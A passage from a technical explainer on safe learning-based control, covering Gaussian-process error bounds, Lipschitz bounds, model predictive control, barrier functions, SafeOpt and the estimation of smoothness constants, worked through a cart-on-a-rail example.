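The information gain γ is also a worst case over the inputs that the machine might have visited. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, pointed out that a control engineer usually designs the controller after collecting the data. The bound then doesn't need to cover other inputs, so the formula can keep the log determinant of the actual data. This is easy to compute, whereas γ is often hard to compute for a given kernel.

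The 2021 bound turned out to be largely a rediscovery. In their 2024 study of SafeOpt, Fiedler and colleagues traced the formula with ln det(I + K/λ) to Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, usually dated 2013, and showed that the 2021 bound matches the thesis bound for λ below 1. The thesis bound is better than the 2017 one, but few people in machine learning had used it.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also checked how often such a band fails. They generated 50 functions with a known norm, drew 10,000 sets of 50 noisy measurements from each, and computed the band for each set. For δ between 0.1 and 0.0001, β lay between 4.2 and 5.0. Their printed formula omits the factor 1/√λ, which the 2024 study includes, so the correct values of β would be larger for λ below 1. The band contained the whole function in every repetition, even at δ = 0.1, where the theorem allows failures in up to a tenth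 of them. Some of this caution is unavoidable because the theorem has to cover the hardest function of norm B, and the researchers warn that randomly generated functions may be easy ones.

### Less waste on the noise

The bound is looser than necessary, mostly because it overestimates the noise error. In the example, the formula allows 0.081 for noise at x = 0, but noise can contribute at most 0.011. The gap comes from the second use of Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the noise error in terms of σ(x). σ(x) is large wherever data are missing, but noise has little effect there because the weights are small.

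If the noise is bounded, adding R(|h₁| + … + |hₙ|) to the smoothness error gives a bound that holds with certainty. For the cart, this bound is 0.175 + 0.011 = 0.186, well below 0.272. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) proves a bound of this type and tightens it further using the measured values.

As data accumulate, a worst-case bound becomes looser relative to one that holds with high probability. With 100 measurements at nearly the same place, each weight is about 0.01, but the worst-case noise error is still 0.01 because all 100 noise values could be at the same limit. If the noise values are independent with mean zero, this is extremely unlikely, and the noise error at that place stays below about 0.003 with 99% probability.

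Reed and colleagues give a probabilistic bound that uses this averaging, but it applies to one x at a time. Their corollary on uniform bounds uses the largest half-width in a region for every x in that region. However, the "for all x" is still outside the probability, so the probability still applies to each input separately.

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, close this gap with a grid. They bound the noise error at each grid point, add up the failure probabilities, and use the continuity of the kernel to cover the space between the points. The grid can be very fine because the bound depends on the number of points only through its logarithm. With 100,000 points on [−1, 1], the half-width at 0 is about 0.22. In their simulations, the new bound beat Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting, and its advantage grew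 with the number of input dimensions. In a simulated control task, Abbasi-Yadkori's bound allowed an input to be certified as safe at the fewest states of the bounds tested.

However, a footnote limits the theorem to inputs fixed in advance, so the weights h don't depend on the noise. In a closed loop they do, for the same reason we needed the betting argument. The bound therefore applies as it stands when an engineer moves a robot arm through a list of preset positions, but not when a cart learns while it drives.

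The same paper also covers noise with heavier tails, and shows how much the sub-Gaussian assumption tightens the bound. On the grid of 100,000 points, the factor that multiplies the noise scale is about 5.9 for sub-Gaussian noise. If the designer knows only the variance of the noise, the factor is about 4,500, because it then grows with the square root of the number of grid points. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) replaces the betting argument with an inequality that adapts to the variance of the noise as the data come in.

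For bounded noise, the tightest error bound that the available information allows is known. In *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) find the largest and smallest values at x among all functions that have norm at most B and fit every measurement to within the noise limit. They show that these extreme values have the familiar form μ ± βσ, provided one tunes the noise variances in the regression separately for each x.

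In the example, the optimal half-width is 0.185 if both measurements are zero, so the simple bound of 0.186 is nearly optimal in that case. If both are 0.5, the optimal half-width falls to 0.156, because fitting those values uses up part of the norm the function is allowed and leaves less for a bump between the measured points.

Computing the optimum can be slow. In a test modelled on a quadrotor in wind, a general-purpose solver took 0.66 seconds on average with data from 100 points and about 303 seconds with 1,000. A controller that needs a bound sooner can stop the search early, because any choice of the tuned variances gives a valid bound, although a suboptimal choice makes it wider.

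Here are the half-widths at x = 0 for the cart, with B = 1 and, where it applies, δ = 0.01:

| Bound | Noise | Inputs | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | bounded | may depend on past data | 125 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | sub-Gaussian | may depend on past data | 0.657 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis | sub-Gaussian | may depend on past data | 0.272 |
| Teutsch and colleagues | sub-Gaussian | fixed in advance | 0.22 |
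| Lahr and colleagues | bounded | any, no probability involved | at most 0.185 |

Two measurements with tiny noise flatter the last row, and the order could change with a lot of noisy data.

Another advantage of the deterministic bounds is that they hold for any subset of the data and for noise that is biased, correlated or even chosen by an adversary, as long as it stays within the limit. Lahr and colleagues argue that the probabilistic bounds don't hold when measurements are thrown away, which engineers often do to keep the regression fast. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe write that any method based on a subset of the data is fine. Both seem partly right under the betting argument. The gambler may skip a step if she decides to before its noise arrives. But if a rule picks the most informative positions after the run, its choice depends on the noise, because each position contains the noise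 from the step before.

### The Lipschitz cone

A designer who would rather not choose a kernel can fall back on a Lipschitz constant L and a noise limit R, as Milanese and Novara did in 2004. On a graph, the range that each measurement allows widens with distance like a cone lying on its side, and the true function has to lie inside all the cones at once:

maxᵢ ( yᵢ − R − L|x − xᵢ| ) ≤ g(x) ≤ minᵢ ( yᵢ + R + L|x − xᵢ| )

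The two limits require no probability or matrix algebra, and they hold however the controller chose the inputs. They are also as tight as the assumptions allow, because each is itself a function with Lipschitz constant L that fits the data. Their midpoint is the best single guess.

For the cart, the comparison with the kernel bounds is quite fair, because a norm of at most 1 with length scale 1 already implies L = 1. If both measurements are zero, g(0) can be anywhere between −0.51 and 0.51 under the cones, but only between −0.185 and 0.185 under the optimal kernel bound. The difference comes from tent-shaped functions, which rise at full slope from −0.5 to a sharp peak at 0 and come down again. These functions satisfy the Lipschitz bound but violate the norm bound. The norm bound's narrower interval is therefore an advantage only if the rail can't have a kink.

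The cone also makes poor use of repeated measurements. A hundred of them at one place narrow the range only if some of the noise values come close to their limits, whereas a regression averages the measurements.

### A grid for random functions

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, keep the kernel but drop the bound on the RKHS norm. They argue that the constants in RKHS bounds are very hard to calculate, and that the RKHS is small compared with the set of functions a GP can produce. They therefore use the Bayesian interpretation and assume Gaussian noise.

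At any single point the error is then Gaussian with standard deviation σ(x), and it is easy to say how likely it is to be large. To cover all points, Lederer and colleagues lay a grid with spacing τ over the inputs. If the grid has M points, each gets a share δ/M of the failure probability. Between grid points, they limit how much μ, σ and g can change. The result, for one fixed data set, is

|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √( 2 ln(M/δ) )·σ(x) + γ(τ) for all x

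Here γ(τ), which has nothing to do with the information gain, collects the changes between grid points and shrinks to zero with τ.

One of those changes requires a Lipschitz constant for g. If physics doesn't supply one, it can be derived from the GP, with a small probability of error. The slope of a random function drawn from a smooth GP is also a GP, so its maximum can be bounded. The formula for this is extremely conservative. With length scale 1, the slope at any given point has a standard deviation of 1, yet for the rail between −1 and 1 the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of about 52. This has little effect on the error bound because the constant is multiplied by the spacing τ, so when τ is 10⁻⁵ it adds only about 0.0005.

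With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 in place of the bounded noise, the half-width at 0 is about 1.1. A 99% interval at 0 alone would have a half-width of 0.45, so covering every point more than doubles it. The half-width of 1.1 is also about four times the 0.272 from the RKHS bound, but the two are hard to compare because draws from the GP don't satisfy the norm bound. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe object that robust control needs a guarantee for a fixed function. They are right for a single machine with an unusual rail, but the RKHS bound needs a valid B, which is difficult to find.

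### More dimensions

The cart has one input variable, while a drone moving in a vertical plane has six state variables. If the designer knows only a Lipschitz constant, the amount of data needed to cover the variables grows very quickly with their number.

If a function on a unit cube has L = 1 and is measured without noise, knowing it to within 0.1 everywhere requires every point of the cube to lie within 0.1 of a measurement. Distance here is measured in the maximum norm, the largest difference in any one coordinate. In one dimension, five measurements are enough, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In six dimensions, the same spacing takes 5⁶ = 15,625 measurements, and an accuracy of 0.05 takes a million.

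Rearranging the measurements can't reduce this number. Each one covers a cube with sides of 0.2, and it takes at least 15,625 of those to fill the unit cube. With fewer, some point is more than 0.1 away from all the data. Even if every measurement is zero, the function could rise or fall from the data at the maximum slope, so its value at that point could be above 0.1 or below −0.1. No single estimate can be within 0.1 of both values. Choosing each input based on earlier results doesn't help either, because if those results are all zero, they don't indicate where to measure next.

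The grids of Lederer and colleagues and of Teutsch and colleagues don't have this problem, because they only divide up the failure probability and don't require measurements at the grid points. In the Bayesian bound on a unit cube, with a spacing of 10⁻⁵ and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of σ(x) grows from 5.7 in one dimension to 12.1 in six. The greater difficulty is collecting enough data to make σ(x) small.

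A smooth kernel helps with that, at least in theory. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, Chowdhury and Gopalan cite a result that the maximum information gain after n measurements grows no faster than (ln n)^(d+1). It follows that if a machine always measures where σ is largest, the largest σ² eventually shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, whatever the dimension. A Lipschitz constant gives no comparable rate. But reaching that rate can take a very large number of measurements. In six dimensions the exponent is 7, and (ln 1,000)⁷ is about 750,000, so at a thousand measurements the growth rate alone guarantees nothing useful, and the designer has to compute σ for the actual data.

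Most machines never visit most of their state space, so the problem is less severe than the count for a full cube suggests. A drone that flies between two shelves needs an accurate model only at the speeds and tilts that occur on that route. The error bound has to be tight there but can be arbitrarily wide elsewhere, provided the controller keeps the drone out of those other states.

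## How does an error bound on the model become a controller that stays safe?

For a single step, it is enough to subtract the total error bound from the position limits of −1 and 1, moving each limit inward. The cart is at x = 0, where the measurements at −0.5 and 0.5 gave a model error bound of 0.272, and the noise adds at most 0.01. The cart therefore lands within 0.282 of the predicted position, so a push is safe for this step if that prediction lies between −0.718 and 0.718.

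Repeating this at every step happens to keep the cart safe for ever, provided the band contains g. The error bound is widest at the ends of the rail, where it is about 0.58. From anywhere on the rail, the push u = −x − μ(x) is aimed at the centre, so the cart lands within 0.59 of it and never leaves [−1, 1].

This only works because the controller can choose a push of any size. Real motors have limits, and most machines have momentum. A drone can be a metre from the wall and safe for the next tenth of a second, but already moving too fast to stop in time. Its controller therefore has to plan several steps ahead, and the model's errors add up over those steps.

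### How errors grow along a plan

Suppose the controller commits to a list of pushes in advance, without checking where the cart lands in between. Let r be the largest possible distance between the cart and its predicted position. In the next step, the cart starts up to r away from where it should be. The value of g there can differ from its value at the predicted position by up to L·r. Model error and noise contribute another 0.282, if we use the bound at x = 0 for the whole rail. The new distance is

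r⁺ = (1 + L)·r + 0.282

The cart's norm bound of 1 implies L = 1, so the first three distances are 0.282, 0.846 and 1.974. After two steps, the predicted position has to be within 0.154 of the centre. After three steps, the cart could be beyond either end of the rail, so no plan passes, even one that keeps the predicted position at the centre.

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) do this calculation for machines with several state variables. They enclose all the states the machine could be in with an ellipsoid, because a linear map turns one ellipsoid into another and a short formula checks whether an ellipsoid satisfies linear constraints. At each step, they pass the ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the physics model. They then enlarge it by the value of βσ at its centre, by a term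 for the curvature of the physics model, and by L times its radius. For the cart, whose physics is linear, this gives the formula above without the noise term. In higher dimensions, the ellipsoids also include space they don't need to. One that encloses a six-dimensional cube reaches almost 2.5 times as far along each axis as the cube does, and the method has to enclose a new box at every step.

Feedback slows the growth. In reality, the controller measures the cart's position after every step, so the plan can include a correction that subtracts any deviation from the next push. The starting error then cancels, which leaves

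r⁺ = L·r + 0.282

and the distances become 0.282, 0.564 and 0.846. With a flatter g, say L = 0.5, the distance would stay below 0.564 however long the plan. The controller can do better still by using μ at the cart's actual position. Then only the model's error and the noise remain, and the distance stays at 0.282.

These corrections use some of the motor's strength. If the cart may be 0.564 off course, the controller has to keep a push of 0.564 in reserve. Koller and colleagues therefore require that every input the feedback might produce stays within the motor's limits. They fix the feedback gains in advance because optimising them together with the plan seemed numerically difficult. A machine with fewer motors than state variables can't cancel every deviation in one step, so feedback helps it less than it helps the cart.

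The same paper also computes the ellipsoids a second way, by linearising the learned model as well as the physics. This replaces the Lipschitz constant of the unknown g with constants for σ and for the slope of μ, which the designer can compute because μ and σ are known.

### Getting stuck after a series of safe steps

A barrier function is a way of avoiding long plans. It is a function h that is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. For the cart, h(x) = 1 − |x| is the distance to the nearer end of the rail. The controller accepts a push only if

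h(x⁺) ≥ 0.5·h(x)

for every g in the band and every possible noise value. The cart can then use up at most half of its remaining distance in one step, so if it starts on the rail, it stays there. At x = 0 the condition is |x⁺| ≤ 0.5, which limits the predicted position to ±0.218. This is much stricter than the ±0.718 for a single step, because the cart has to slow down before it gets near the end. The cruise controller of Zheng and colleagues uses a barrier condition with a margin of this kind for the model error.

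The argument assumes that some push passes the test wherever the cart ends up, which can fail if the motor is weak. Suppose the motor can push by at most 0.3 and both measurements were zero, so the model predicts g = 0 everywhere. At x = 0.75 the error bound is 0.305. A push of −0.2 passes the test, but the cart could then land as far out as 0.865. The error bound there is 0.43, and only a push of at least 0.37 towards the centre would pass, which is more than the motor can deliver.

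A controller is recursively feasible if having an acceptable input now guarantees that it will have one at the next step. For a barrier function, the designer has to prove that every state with h(x) ≥ 0 has an input that passes for all functions in the band. If the proof fails, it may succeed for a smaller region. For example, with h(x) = 0.7 − |x|, a push of at most 0.3 passes at every position from −0.7 to 0.7. The controller then keeps the cart out of the outer 30% of the rail until it has more data.

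A designer can also place such a test between another controller and the motors, an arrangement called a safety filter or a shield. The shield lets a proposed input through if it passes the test and otherwise substitutes one that does. With a GP model, the shield checks the input against the whole band μ ± βσ. Shields are convenient because the other controller can be anything, including a learning algorithm that doesn't account for safety. But Prajapat and colleagues point out in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* that shields and similar add-ons usually lose any performance guarantee the original algorithm had.

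Koller and colleagues give an example of how this happens. A machine starts at 0 on the integers and can move by −1, 0 or 1. Negative positions are forbidden. The reward is 2 at position −1, 1 at position 1 and 0 elsewhere. A controller that ignores safety proposes a move to −1. The closest safe move is to stay put, so the shield keeps the machine at 0 forever. Moving to 1 would also have been safe and would have earned a reward of 1. Koller and colleagues therefore plan for safety and performance together.

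### Always keeping a way back

Koller and colleagues use model predictive control (MPC). At every step, the controller plans a short sequence of inputs, applies only the first, and plans again from the state the machine reaches. Every ellipsoid along the plan must satisfy the constraints, and the last one must lie inside a known safe set. From any state in this set, a backup controller keeps the machine within its constraints forever.

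When the planner finds no such plan, the controller follows the rest of its previous plan, which still leads to the safe set, and then switches to the backup controller. It therefore always has a certified input, even without a proof that the planning problem always has a solution. If the band contained the true function when the controller made the old plan, that plan remains safe for the real machine, however new measurements change the band.

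The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine satisfies its constraints at all times. Besides the error bound and the backup controller, it assumes that the machine starts in the safe set and moves without process noise. Noise affects only the measurements used to learn the model, and the controller has the exact state when it plans.

In the main simulation, a cart had to carry an upright pendulum along a rail and stop 0.4 units from the end without letting the pendulum hit the floor. The comparison method, which used chance constraints and had no return plan, failed in 87.5%, 10.4% and 18.7% of runs with planning horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps. The safe method, with a two-step return plan, never failed at these horizons. At 15 steps it performed almost as well as the comparison method, with a cost of 163 against 153 for the latter's successful runs. At 5 steps,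 its cost was above 1,000 against 282.

This is good evidence that a return plan matters, but it doesn't test the theorem. The simulations used β = 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative. Their backup controller was also based on the true dynamics, linearised around the upright position, and a designer with an uncertain model wouldn't know those dynamics. Each setting had six repetitions of eight episodes, or 48 episodes in total. Even if these were independent, 48 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

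### When no plan passes

With little data, the error bound may be so wide that the planner rejects every plan. The backup controller then keeps running, and the machine stays safe but doesn't perform its task. This still satisfies the theorem, because staying in the safe set is enough to satisfy it.

Whether the machine can leave the safe set depends on the data it collects there. Measurements from inside the set narrow the error band near the edge, and the planner may then be able to certify a plan that steps outside and returns. Koller and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with return plans of one to five steps. With one step, the pendulum could barely leave the safe set, and new measurements soon added little to the model. Four steps worked best. With five, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that exploration became too cautious. If the backup controller always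 brings the machine to rest at the same point, the measurements may all come from there, and the band elsewhere may never narrow.

A machine may still be safe when a test fails. If the cart's error bound at 0 were 0.6, every push would fail the barrier test with the factor 0.5, because the cart could land up to 0.61 from the predicted position and the test allows only 0.5 from the centre. Yet a push aimed at the centre would certainly keep the cart on the rail. So an engineer should check whether a less demanding test would be enough before concluding that more data are needed.

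### Regions of recovery that grow with data

In many applications the machine must also return to a goal, such as the upright position of a pendulum. A region of attraction is a set of states from which the machine always returns to the goal without leaving the set. Berkenkamp and colleagues compute such regions with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If v falls at every step from every state in the set where v(x) ≤ c, the machine can't leave that set and ends up at the goal. For a mechanical system, energy is a natural candidate for v.

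The true next state is unknown, so the method uses an upper bound on v there. The bound is v at the predicted next state plus L_v·β·σ, where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v. The method can't check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid and requires v to fall by an extra margin, proportional to the grid spacing, to cover the states in between. The algorithm then searches for the controller with the largest certified region. With probability at least 1 − δ, every region it certifies lies inside the true region of attraction of the corresponding controller.

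The cart example shows how more measurements can enlarge the region. Here the cart has a maximum push of 0.3, there is no process noise, as in the paper, and v(x) = |x|. The theorem requires a smooth v, so this is only an illustration. Far from the centre, the controller pushes inwards as hard as it can, so |x| is certain to fall wherever the error bound is below 0.3. After the first two measurements, the bound is below 0.3 out to about |x| = 0.74. Two more measurements of zero, at −0.75 and 0.75, reduce the bound at the ends of the rail from 0.58 to just under 0.3, so the region then covers the whole rail.

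The test fails near the centre. From x = 0.1 the controller can aim for 0, but the model's error is over 0.2, so we can't guarantee that the cart will get any closer. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume an initial controller that already brings the machine to the goal from a small set of states around it. A designer might build this controller from the physics model, which is often accurate close to the goal.

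The grid is the main obstacle to using this method on machines with more state variables. For the cart, a grid of 10,000 points reduces the extra margin to about 0.0005. The same spacing in six state variables would take 10²⁴ points.

### SafeOpt, the case without motion

Sui and colleagues' SafeOpt algorithm avoids these difficulties because every trial starts afresh. An engineer tuning a controller with it treats each whole run as one measurement. Each option is a setting, such as a feedback gain, and its score could be the smallest distance the machine kept from the wall. A setting is safe if its true score is above a threshold.

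Suppose the threshold is 0, the score changes by at most 2 per unit of gain, and the engineer knows that a gain of 1 scores at least 0.4. Then every gain from 0.8 to 1.2 is safe. A trial at 1.2 might raise the lower bound on the score there to 0.5, which would certify gains up to 1.45. At each round, SafeOpt considers the certified settings that could still be the best or whose measurement could enlarge the certified set. It tries the one with the widest error interval.

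The algorithm can always return to its initial setting, so it can't get stuck in a state without safe options. It also has no model error to carry from step to step. But somebody has to return the machine to its starting point after each trial, and Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the resulting controller is specific to the task.

SafeOpt can't get past a range of unsafe settings to reach safe ones beyond it. If gains from 1.6 to 1.8 are unsafe, it will never try 1.9, however good that setting may be. The same limit applies to safe exploration of systems with dynamics. Prajapat and colleagues compare their method only with policies it could reach by a continuous series of safe changes, because reaching the others might require an unsafe experiment.

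### Why one δ can cover an unlimited run

In all these methods, δ is still the probability that the band doesn't contain the true dynamics, and it doesn't grow with the length of the run. If the band does contain them, the proofs for MPC, barrier functions and Lyapunov functions work by induction, since each certified input takes the machine to a state that also has one.

The induction fails if the process noise is unbounded. If Gaussian noise pushes the cart off the rail with probability at least p > 0 at every step, the probability of staying on the rail for n steps is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

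How much this matters depends on the margin. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the cart aims for the centre with a perfect model, only a 100-sigma event would throw it off, which is too unlikely to worry about. But if a racing car hugs the edge of the track with a margin of four standard deviations and takes 60 independent steps per second, the noise toward the edge would exceed the margin about seven times an hour. With a margin of six standard deviations, this would happen about once in 200 days of continuous driving.

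An engineer with Gaussian noise can still guarantee safety for a stated period by adding the risk from noise to δ. Koller and colleagues chose a deterministic system partly because, they say, it is difficult to design a backup controller and a safe set that remain valid forever in a stochastic system.

### Following whole functions

Another weakness of ellipsoids is that they allow a new worst-case value of g at every step. The cart's interval after two steps includes runs in which g(0) is 0.27 on one visit and −0.27 on the next, even though the rail doesn't change between visits. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat and colleagues avoid this by drawing whole functions from the GP and following each one through the plan, so g(0) stays the same throughout a run.

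No finite number of draws will include g itself. The theorem only needs one of them to be within a tolerance ε of g everywhere, and the controller doesn't have to know which one it is. The proof starts with the probability that a draw from the GP stays within ε of zero everywhere, written e^(−φ(ε)). Centring the tolerance band on another function f in the RKHS, instead of on zero, multiplies this probability by a factor no smaller than e^(−‖f‖²/2). The norm bound and the data therefore give a lower limit on the chance that a draw is close to g. (GP draws have an infinite RKHS norm and g has a finite one, but their values can still be close everywhere.)

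If each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being close enough, then δ = 0.01 requires about 53,000 draws. Half of δ is allotted to the chance that no draw is close enough, and the other half to the measurement noise. The probability in this guarantee is therefore taken over the computer's random draws as well as the noise.

The controller surrounds each function's path with a tube that accounts for ε and the process noise. For the cart without feedback, the tube's radius after k steps is (ε + 0.01)·(2ᵏ − 1). With ε = 0.01, the radius is 0.02, 0.06 and 0.14 for the first three steps, compared with 0.282, 0.846 and 1.974 under the interval method. The paths also spread apart, but only as far as they can when each follows one fixed function at every step.

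As ε shrinks, the required number of draws grows faster than any power of 1/ε for the squared exponential kernel and exponentially in a power of 1/ε for Matérn kernels. For a simulated car, the paper shows the sets obtained from 200, 20,000 and 20 million draws.

Once the controller has found a safe plan, it must be able to find one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. This can fail if the cart lands somewhere that one of the drawn functions didn't predict, even when the original plan was safe for all of them. From the new position, that function might predict that the rest of the plan ends in a crash, and there may be no plan that is safe for all the functions. The controller therefore discards any function whose predictions have shifted by more than ε and the noise could explain. A function within ε of g always passes this check. The method also needs a final set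 in which a single known input keeps all the drawn models safe. Under these assumptions, and with bounded noise, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that if the controller finds a plan at the start, it will find one at every later step.

### Learning on purpose, without resets

A controller that only avoids danger may never collect the data it needs to improve its model. The method in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* therefore aims its safe plans at states where the model is uncertain. The machine may not reach those states because the model has errors, but Prajapat and colleagues prove that it learns something whether or not it reaches them.

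Suppose the designer wants to find every place where the model's uncertainty exceeds 0.05. The cart plans three steps without feedback toward an uncertain state, and the noise limit is 0.01. If the uncertainty were below 0.05 along the whole path, the cart would end up within (0.05 + 0.01)·7 = 0.42 of the planned position. If it ends up more than 0.42 away, it must have passed through an uncertain place and taken a measurement there. If it ends up within 0.42, it takes a measurement near the target, which is also informative if the designer set the target uncertainty high enough.

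The function contains a limited amount of information, so this process must end, but the upper bound on how long it takes can be large. That bound grows exponentially with the planning horizon if the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the controller is above 1, though good feedback can bring the constant below 1. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of measurements any algorithm needs, and describes its own exploration as close to optimal for the squared exponential kernel. The lower bound raises ln(1/ε) to half the number of state variables, and the upper bound raises it to twice that number. For six variables and ε = 0.01, these powers differ by a factor of about a million, ignoring constants. So "close" refers to how the bounds scale with 1/ε, and a designer couldn't use either bound to schedule an experiment.

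The practical version of the algorithm learns only what the task needs. It stops exploring when the best reward possible under any function in the band is close to the reward it can guarantee under all of them. It keeps a safe return plan but replans along the way, so the machine rarely has to go back. It checks safety by following sampled functions, as in the previous method.

In the simulations, a drone with six state variables tracked a heart-shaped path, and a car with four followed a track. With ten random seeds for each task, the method's cumulative shortfall compared with a controller that knew the dynamics was about ten times smaller than that of two alternatives, one that didn't learn and one that explored for 500 or 1,000 steps before starting the task. Computing a control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on average. These results support the claim about efficiency, but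 ten seeds per task are too few to say much about a small failure probability.

### Safety as an average over an episode

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies sampled functions to reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves over repeated attempts, or episodes, by collecting rewards and costs. The method draws functions from the GP before seeing any data, then clips them to the current error band after each episode. The controller must satisfy its safety limit under every clipped function. It must also collect a minimum amount of information, but this requirement has no effect when the most rewarding behaviour is already informative enough.

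Their safety limit is on the expected total cost of an episode. If the cart incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends off the rail and the limit is 0.05, the cart may leave the rail in up to one episode in 20. This guarantee is weaker than MPC's, but with Gaussian noise no method can guarantee that the cart will never leave the rail. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every controller used during learning keeps its expected cost below the limit. The theorem assumes that at least one controller is known from the start to be safe for all functions the prior allows, and that the machine returns to a starting state after each episode.

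To allow for the gap between g and the closest sample, the proof tightens the limit by

ζ·√d·T²·C / s

where ζ is the size of the gap, d the number of state variables, T the number of steps in an episode, C the largest cost per step and s the standard deviation of the noise. For the cart with T = 50, C = 1 and s = 0.01, this is 250,000·ζ. A limit of 0.05 would then require ζ to be below 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the number of draws needed for such a small gap would be enormous. Less noise makes it worse, because the proof relies on the noise to blur the difference between the true function and the sampled one. Vignola and colleagues describe their required number of samples as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer are enough in practice.

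The GP version stayed within the safety limit in every episode of two simulated tasks, swinging up a simple pendulum and a pendulum on a cart, with five random seeds each. A version that checked only the mean prediction μ violated the limit in both tasks. Another experiment used a remote-controlled race car running at 60 steps per second, with an ensemble of neural networks in place of the GP, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Here the limit applied to the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with an obstacle made of tyres. With three seeds, the car stayed within this limit while its driving improved. Checking only the ensemble's average led to greater energy losses during training.

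## Can anyone know the smoothness constants?

Every guarantee so far has taken L or B as given. For the cart we set both to 1. A frequentist theorem no longer applies if the true norm of g is above B. An engineer with a real rail has to get L and B from physics, simulation or the data.

### What L means

With L = 1, moving the cart by a centimetre changes the extra push g by at most a centimetre. If the push comes from a sagging rail, it depends on the rail's slope, so L depends on how sharply the rail bends. Someone who knows the rail's stiffness and the cart's weight can calculate a limit on that bending. If the push comes from air drag, a force c·v² at speeds up to V has a slope of at most 2cV, so rough upper limits on c and V are enough to bound L.

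*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) names detailed simulation as another source. A simulator can help even though g is by definition the part of the dynamics that the designer's model leaves out, because the simulator doesn't have to predict g accurately. Its dynamics only have to be at least as steep as the real machine's.

Some machines have no finite Lipschitz constant L. A robot arm that just misses a rigid wall within a time step keeps its velocity, but one that starts slightly closer hits the wall and bounces back, so the next velocity jumps as a function of the present position. Dry friction allows a finite L, even though the friction force jumps when the direction of motion changes, because a slow enough cart stops within one time step. With no other forces acting, the change in velocity per step is therefore a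 line of slope −1 near zero speed, with a corner on each side where it becomes flat. A soft bumper also produces a corner, at the position where contact begins. Functions with corners can have a finite L, but many kernels exclude such functions.

### What B means

The RKHS norm depends on the kernel as well as on the function. For one simple kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|), it has an explicit formula on the interval [−1, 1]:

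‖f‖² = ½·( f(−1)² + f(1)² ) + ½·∫ ( f(x)² + f′(x)² ) dx

This kernel is the roughest of three Matérn kernels that Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, use to test methods of estimating the norm. The formula adds up squared slopes, so a short steep stretch costs little. The norm for the next smoother kernel includes the squared second derivative, and the one after that the third. The paper gives exact norms for several functions on [−1, 1]:

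| Function | Roughest kernel | Middle kernel | Smoothest kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute value of x | 1.53 | infinite | infinite |
| x² | 1.59 | 3.23 | 3.59 |
| exp(−x/2) | 1.74 | 1.85 | 1.39 |
| sin(2πx) | 4.50 | 21.2 | 64.7 |

The bound B = 5 holds for the sine wave under the roughest kernel but is too small by a factor of 13 under the smoothest. The norm of the exponential function rises and then falls as the kernel gets smoother, so smoother kernels don't always give larger norms.

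The norm also depends on the length scale ℓ. Under the squared exponential kernel, a rise of 0.3 over a distance of 0.1 requires a norm of at least 1.5 if ℓ = 0.5 and at least 3.0 if ℓ = 1. The rail is the same in both cases, so it makes no sense to ask an engineer for "the norm of g" before fixing the kernel and all its parameters.

The first row of the table matters most for friction and contact, because the absolute value has a corner. No real corner is perfectly sharp (a rubber bumper, for example, compresses gradually), and rounding the corner makes the norm finite under the middle kernel. But the norm is about 10 if the corner is rounded over a distance of 0.01, and about 100 if it is rounded over 0.0001. L is 1 in both cases, but the designer would have to know the microscopic shape of the contact to choose B. Under the roughest kernel, the norm stays close to 1.53.

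The squared exponential kernel is even more restrictive, and its RKHS excludes some very simple functions. Suppose the whole rail is slightly tilted, so that g(x) = 0.1 everywhere. This function has an infinite norm. To see why, write a member of the RKHS as a sum of c₀e₀ + c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + …, where

eₙ(x) = (x/ℓ)ⁿ·exp(−x²/2ℓ²)/√n!

These functions are perpendicular to each other and have norm 1, so the squared norm of the sum is c₀² + c₁² + c₂² + …. For the constant function 1, the nonzero squared coefficients are 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on. They shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. The sum is also infinite for every other nonzero polynomial.

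This does little harm in practice for constants. With ℓ = 1, the first four of those terms give a function that stays within 0.002 of 1 on the whole rail and has a norm of only 1.48. A designer can allow for the small difference, or put the tilt into the physics model and learn the rest. Corners are harder, since even a rounded corner can have an infinite norm under this kernel. Wenzel and colleagues leave the squared exponential kernel out of their study, partly because its RKHS is so small.

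### Why engineering knowledge doesn't yield B

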